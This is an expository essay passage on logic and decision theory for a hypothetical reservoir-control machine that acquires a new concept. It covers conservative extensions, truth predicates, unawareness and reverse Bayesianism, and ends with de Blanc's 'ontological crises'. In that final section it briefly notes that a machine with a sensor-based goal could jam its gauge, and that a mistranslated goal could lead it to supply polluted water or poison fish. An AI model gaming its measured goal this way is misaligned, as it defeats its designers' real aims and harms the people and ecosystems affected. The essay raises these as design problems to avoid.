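Checking that an extension is conservative also matters for self-trust. T can describe T′ by treating M as a meaningless symbol and coding the new sentences as numbers. For the extension without the record, T can verify that the replacement of M(n) always works, so it proves □′φ → □φ for every old sentence φ, where □′ means provability in T′. The machine can therefore prove that using T′ to reason about water is no riskier than using T. It still can't prove □′φ → φ unless it can already prove φ. T′ proves everything T proves, so if T proved □′φ → φ, it would also prove the soundness statement □φ → φ, and by Löb's theorem it would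 then prove φ.

### Do the general rules apply to the new word?

Suppose nobody ever cleans the pipe. From M(99) and the persistence axiom, the machine can prove M(100), M(101) and so on, one season at a time. To prove that mussels will be present in every later season, it needs induction for a formula containing M. T has an induction axiom for each property that its language could express when the designer wrote it, and M was not one of them.

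MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes *Peano Arithmetic* explain that the induction schema is weaker than the principle behind it. Under that principle, any collection with 0 and the number after each of its members contains every number. The schema covers only collections that some predicate of the language names.

The philosopher Vann McGee therefore distinguishes a list of axioms from an *open-ended schema*, which continues to hold however we extend the language. If we accept induction as an open-ended schema, we have accepted it for M before anyone has thought of mussels. The logician Solomon Feferman took a similar view. In *Unfolding Finitist Arithmetic*, Feferman and Strahm (2010) state induction for a variable P that stands for any predicate, and they let us later replace P with predicates from outside any language fixed in advance. In *Unfolding schematic formal systems*, Strahm (2007)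 requires that we recognise the new language as expressing meaningful notions.

This condition still requires the designer's judgement, as a vaguer term shows. Let F(n) mean "n mussels are too few to matter". F(0) seems true, and one more mussel never seems to make the difference, so F(n) implies F(n + 1). By induction, no number of mussels matters. Forbidding induction on F would not solve the problem, because a million separate steps also lead from F(0) to F(1,000,000). This is the ancient *sorites* paradox, about how many grains make a heap. The designer would do better to replace F with a measured limit, such as "n mussels reduce the flow by less than 1%".

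We have good reason to allow induction for any term with a definite meaning, because we can reach every whole number from 0 by adding 1, whatever property we are considering. The machine's other general rules lack this justification. Its designers may have written "every stoppage ends within a day" after looking at four kinds of stoppage, which doesn't show that a stoppage caused by mussels will end within a day. The machine should therefore store the reason for each general rule, so that someone can tell whether it still applies.

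### A word for truth

The effect of the decision about induction is clearest when the new word is "true". For example, let T be Peano arithmetic, and suppose we add a predicate Tr(x), meaning "x is the code number of a true sentence of the old language".

We could add one axiom for each old sentence φ:

Tr(the code number of φ) ↔ φ.

These axioms are conservative, even if we allow induction for formulas containing Tr. Any proof is finite, so it uses the truth axioms for only finitely many sentences, say φ and χ. We can then replace Tr(x) throughout with "x is the code number of φ, and φ; or x is the code number of χ, and χ". This is a formula of the old language, so the proof becomes an ordinary proof in T.

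A stronger set of axioms describes how the truth of a sentence depends on its parts:

- An equation is true if and only if both sides have the same value.
- "Not φ" is true if and only if φ is not true.
- "φ and χ" is true if and only if φ and χ are both true.
- "For every x, φ(x)" is true if and only if φ(n) is true for every number n.

Each of these is a single statement about all old sentences, and by Tarski's theorem no old formula could satisfy them. Even so, Henryk Kotlarski, Stanisław Krajewski and Alistair Lachlan proved in 1981 that they are conservative over Peano arithmetic if we allow induction only for old formulas. The machine can then express general claims about truth, but it can't prove anything new about numbers.

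If we also allow induction for formulas containing Tr, T′ can reason as follows:

1. Let Q(n) mean "every sentence with a proof in T of at most n lines is true". Q(0) holds because no proof has 0 lines.
2. Suppose Q(n), and take a proof with n + 1 lines. By Q(n), all lines before the last are true.
3. The last line is an axiom of T or follows from earlier lines by a rule. T′ can prove that T's axioms are all true and that its rules lead only from truths to truths, so the last line is true.
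4. This establishes Q(n + 1). By induction, Q(n) holds for every n, so everything T proves is true.
5. The sentence 0 = 1 is not true, so T does not prove it.

T′ therefore proves that T is consistent, and it proves □φ → φ for every old sentence φ. This is the whole soundness schema for T, which T could not prove. Line 4 needs induction for Q, which contains Tr, and line 3 needs similar induction to show that T's induction axioms are true.

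The argument uses T's axioms to show that T's axioms are true, so it is not an independent check. If the reservoir machine wrongly assumes that debris can never block the overflow channel, adding a truth predicate will only lead it to conclude that the assumption is true.

But the new word can expose some errors in arithmetic. Adding to Peano arithmetic the false axiom that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent gives a consistent but unsound theory. If we also add the truth axioms and full induction, the theory proves that everything Peano arithmetic proves is true, and hence that Peano arithmetic is consistent. This contradicts the false axiom, so the original theory was consistent only because it lacked the new word.

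Löb's theorem also applies to T′, so although T′ can prove the soundness statements for T, it can prove □′φ → φ only if it proves φ. Tr cannot simply be extended to sentences that contain Tr, because the diagonal lemma gives a sentence λ equivalent to "λ is not true". A second truth predicate, covering the sentences of T′, would let a still larger theory prove T′ sound, but repeating this step produces an endless sequence of theories, like the chains of theories for successors.

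Feferman's *Reflecting on incompleteness* (1991) is about such sequences of larger systems, which he regards as implicit in accepting the first one. He and Strahm later studied which operations and predicates we ought to accept once we have accepted a given system. The answer depends heavily on the starting system. Starting from a basic arithmetic with "not", "and" and "every", they reach *predicative analysis*, a theory of sets of numbers that is much stronger than Peano arithmetic. If the starting system cannot express "every number" within a larger formula, they get no further than *primitive recursive arithmetic*, which is weaker than Peano arithmetic.

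All of these new predicates are built from the original system's concepts. Reasoning about its own theory could show the reservoir machine that it should have a word for truth, but would never give it a word for mussels.

### Being unaware

Logicians and economists study a similar problem under the name *unawareness*. In 1988, Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern proposed a logic that separates two types of belief. An agent *implicitly* believes every sentence that is true in all the worlds it considers possible. It *explicitly* believes a sentence if it is aware of the sentence and implicitly believes it. For each world, the model includes a list of the sentences the agent is aware of.

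Suppose the reservoir machine's list contains every sentence it can build from its present vocabulary, which lacks the word "mussels". It then has no explicit beliefs about mussels, not even that they either are or are not in the pipe. It also cannot explicitly believe "I am unaware of mussels", because that sentence contains the missing word. Halpern and Leandro Rêgo later added a way to say "some sentence", so that an agent can believe there is something it is unaware of without naming it. Similarly, the machine can have a credence that the next stoppage will be of a new kind without naming that kind.

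In 1998, the economists Eddie Dekel, Barton Lipman and Aldo Rustichini proved that the usual models of knowledge in economics leave no room for unawareness. These models have a set of possible states, and what an agent knows are *events*, which are sets of states. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini asked for three things:

- If I am unaware of an event, I do not know it, and I do not know that I do not know it.
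- I never know that I am unaware of a particular event.
- If I am unaware of an event, I am unaware of being unaware of it.

Now suppose I am unaware of mussels in the pipe.

1. I am also unaware of being unaware of them.
2. So I do not know that I do not know that I am unaware of mussels.
3. But "I do not know that I am unaware of mussels" holds in every state, because I never know such a thing.
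4. The usual models assume that an agent knows whatever holds in every state. So I do know it, which contradicts line 2.

An agent in these models is therefore aware of everything. We could drop the assumption in line 4. But if the agent still knows the consequences of everything it knows, then an agent that is unaware of even one thing knows nothing.

This result does not apply to Fagin and Halpern's explicit beliefs, because an agent does not explicitly believe a sentence containing a word it lacks, even if that sentence is true in every world. Aviad Heifetz, Martin Meier and Burkhard Schipper (2006) avoid the result by using several sets of states, each corresponding to a different vocabulary. It does not apply to the reservoir machine either. The machine believes every logical truth of its own language, but "I do not know that I am unaware of mussels" isn't a sentence of that language.

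Some economists had used the first condition on the list as a definition, so that being unaware of something means not knowing it and not knowing that one does not know it. This definition does not suit the reservoir machine, because a consistent machine never proves that it does not prove a sentence. It would therefore count as unaware of every sentence it fails to prove, including 0 = 1 and "the water passes mark 9", which its language could express all along.

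### Credences after a new word arrives

Once the machine has a word for mussels, it needs credences for sentences that contain the word. Bayes' rule doesn't provide these credences, because it starts from a prior and the machine had no prior for these sentences.

Suppose a pump has slowed, and the machine gives credence 0.6 to "the pump is worn" and 0.4 to "debris is blocking the intake". It then learns that mussels are another possible cause and gives them 0.10. Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed in 2013 that the ratio between the old credences should stay the same, so the two old explanations share the remaining 0.90 and become 0.54 and 0.36. They call this *reverse Bayesianism*. Ordinary conditioning also keeps the ratios between the remaining possibilities, but it removes possibilities instead of adding them. If the machine later ruled out mussels, conditioning would restore the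 original 0.6 and 0.4.

Karni and Vierø derived the rule from assumptions about choice, including that discovering a new possibility should not change which of two bets an agent prefers if the bets differ only in the old cases. The rule does not determine how much credence the new case should get, so the figure of 0.10 has to come from elsewhere. If the machine had already set aside 0.10 for "some other cause", it could move that credence to mussels and leave its other credences unchanged. In a later paper, Karni and Vierø also consider agents who expect to discover things they cannot yet describe.

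The philosopher Anna Mahtani found a problem with applying the rule to every pair of old sentences. Suppose you are staying in a flat that your friend Bob rents from a landlord who also lives there. You hear someone singing in the shower and think it equally likely to be Bob or the landlord. As far as you know, Bob is the only tenant, so you also give credence 1/2 to "the singer is a tenant". Then you realize there might be another tenant. If Bob and the landlord remain equally likely, the singer is now more likely to be a tenant than to be the landlord. You can keep both ratios only if you give the other tenant no chance of being the singer.

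The same thing happens with the pump. Before the machine knew about mussels, "something is blocking the intake" and "debris is blocking the intake" had the same credence. It now has to choose which of them keeps its old ratio to wear:

| Sentence | Before | Keep the ratio of wear to debris | Keep the ratio of wear to blockage |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pump is worn | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| Debris is blocking the intake | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
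| Mussels are blocking the intake | no sentence | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Something is blocking the intake | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.40 |

Restricting reverse Bayesianism to the most specific old cases would keep the ratio of Bob to the landlord, but Mahtani's other example shows that this is not enough. You are about to toss a fair coin and believe that the tails side always shows a lion. You then realise that some coins have a different picture on that side. Your credences in heads and tails should keep their ratio, but your credence in seeing a lion should fall. Your old credences had the same pattern in both examples, so they cannot determine which ratio to keep.

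How the machine should revise its credences depends on why it held the old ones. If it based its 0.6 and 0.4 on how often wear and debris had slowed the pump before, it should keep the ratio of wear to debris. If it used a pressure test that distinguishes a worn pump from a pipe blocked by anything, it should keep the ratio of wear to blockage of any kind.

Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson (2021) argue that a new possibility can also change how existing evidence bears on old ones. In their example, your partner claims to be working late, but you see her enter your best friend's house. You become convinced that they are having an affair rather than just being friends. Someone then suggests they may be planning a surprise party for your birthday. This should make an affair seem less likely relative to friendship, even though you had already considered both.

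One reply is to go back to the credences you had before you saw the visit. Suppose you considered 1,000 situations equally likely. Of these, 100 involved an affair, and 50 of those included a secret visit. The other 900 involved friendship, and only 10 of those included a secret visit. After seeing the visit, you think an affair is five times as likely as friendship. The suggestion about the party adds, say, 90 situations in which friends meet in secret. Now 50 of the situations with a secret visit involve an affair and 100 involve friendship, so friendship is twice as likely.

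The ratio between the original 50 and 10 has not changed, so reverse Bayesianism holds for the old situations. It fails for the sentence "they are just friends", which also covers the 90 new situations. The reply works only if we apply the rule to situations and not to that sentence, which is the same choice that Mahtani's examples leave open.

Richard Pettigrew asked whether the usual arguments for Bayes' rule could also provide a rule for changing credences when a new possibility comes up. He found that they support different rules, some too weak and others too strong, and concluded that rationality constrains these changes much less than it constrains learning from evidence. A designer can still make the changes less arbitrary by having the machine store the evidence for its credences. When its language gains a new word, the machine can then reconsider that evidence instead of just rescaling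 its old credences.

### Goals stated in the old words

A new vocabulary can also make it unclear what the machine should aim for. Peter de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an *ontological crisis*. In his example, an agent's goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature, and its designers specified that goal in terms of the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts quantum physics, its new model may not contain atoms as well-defined objects, in which case the goal no longer has a clear meaning.

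A designer could avoid such a crisis by stating the goal in terms of the agent's sensor readings, which keep their meaning when the model changes. De Blanc rejects this because designers care about the world, not the readings. A reservoir machine that only had to keep the gauge below mark 9 could do so by jamming the gauge.

He proposes translating the goal instead. His method covers models with a finite number of hidden states. Each action moves the model from one state to another, and each state produces sensor readings, both with certain probabilities. He searches for a map that turns each new state into a probability distribution over old states, and a second map in the other direction.

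We test a pair of maps by starting with a new state, translating it into old states, using the old model to predict the effect of an action, and translating the result back. The result should match the new model's direct prediction as closely as possible. We also run the test in the other direction and compare the sensor readings. De Blanc measures the disagreement with *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another. The value of a new state is then the average value of the old states it maps to.

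He tried this on an agent in a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four positions, and its goal is to stand at the right end. It can move left or right, and sees only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between. It then discovers that there are five positions. In the best of ten searches, the map sent each end of the new corridor to the same end of the old one. It sent the second position to the old second and the fourth to the old third, and divided the middle one almost equally between the old second and third. The right end therefore has value 1 and every other position 0, as we would expect.

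De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and too slow for large models, and it requires the agent's sensors and actions to stay the same. A more basic problem is that he requires the map to depend only on how states behave, whatever names the designer gave them, so it can confuse states that behave alike. Suppose a valve switches a village between a clean well and a polluted one, and no sensor shows which well is in use. Turning the valve leads from either state to the other, so the two states behave alike, and a map that swaps them scores as well as one that does not. If the goal is to supply clean water, the machine might translate it into supplying polluted water. The designer could prevent this by also requiring the maps to preserve what the machine believes about the current state.

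A correct translation may still leave out something that matters. Once the reservoir machine's model includes mussels, the machine might evaluate a plan to poison them, which would also kill the fish downstream. Its old model did not include fish, so two new states that differ only in whether the fish are alive correspond to the same old state and get the same value. The designers left out living organisms because they saw no need to model them, but they may change their minds once poison is an option.

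De Blanc's searches found several locally best maps, so the machine could translate its goal with each good map and consult a person before taking any action on which the translations differ. This precaution would catch the mistake about the valve, but the fish would have no value under any of the maps.
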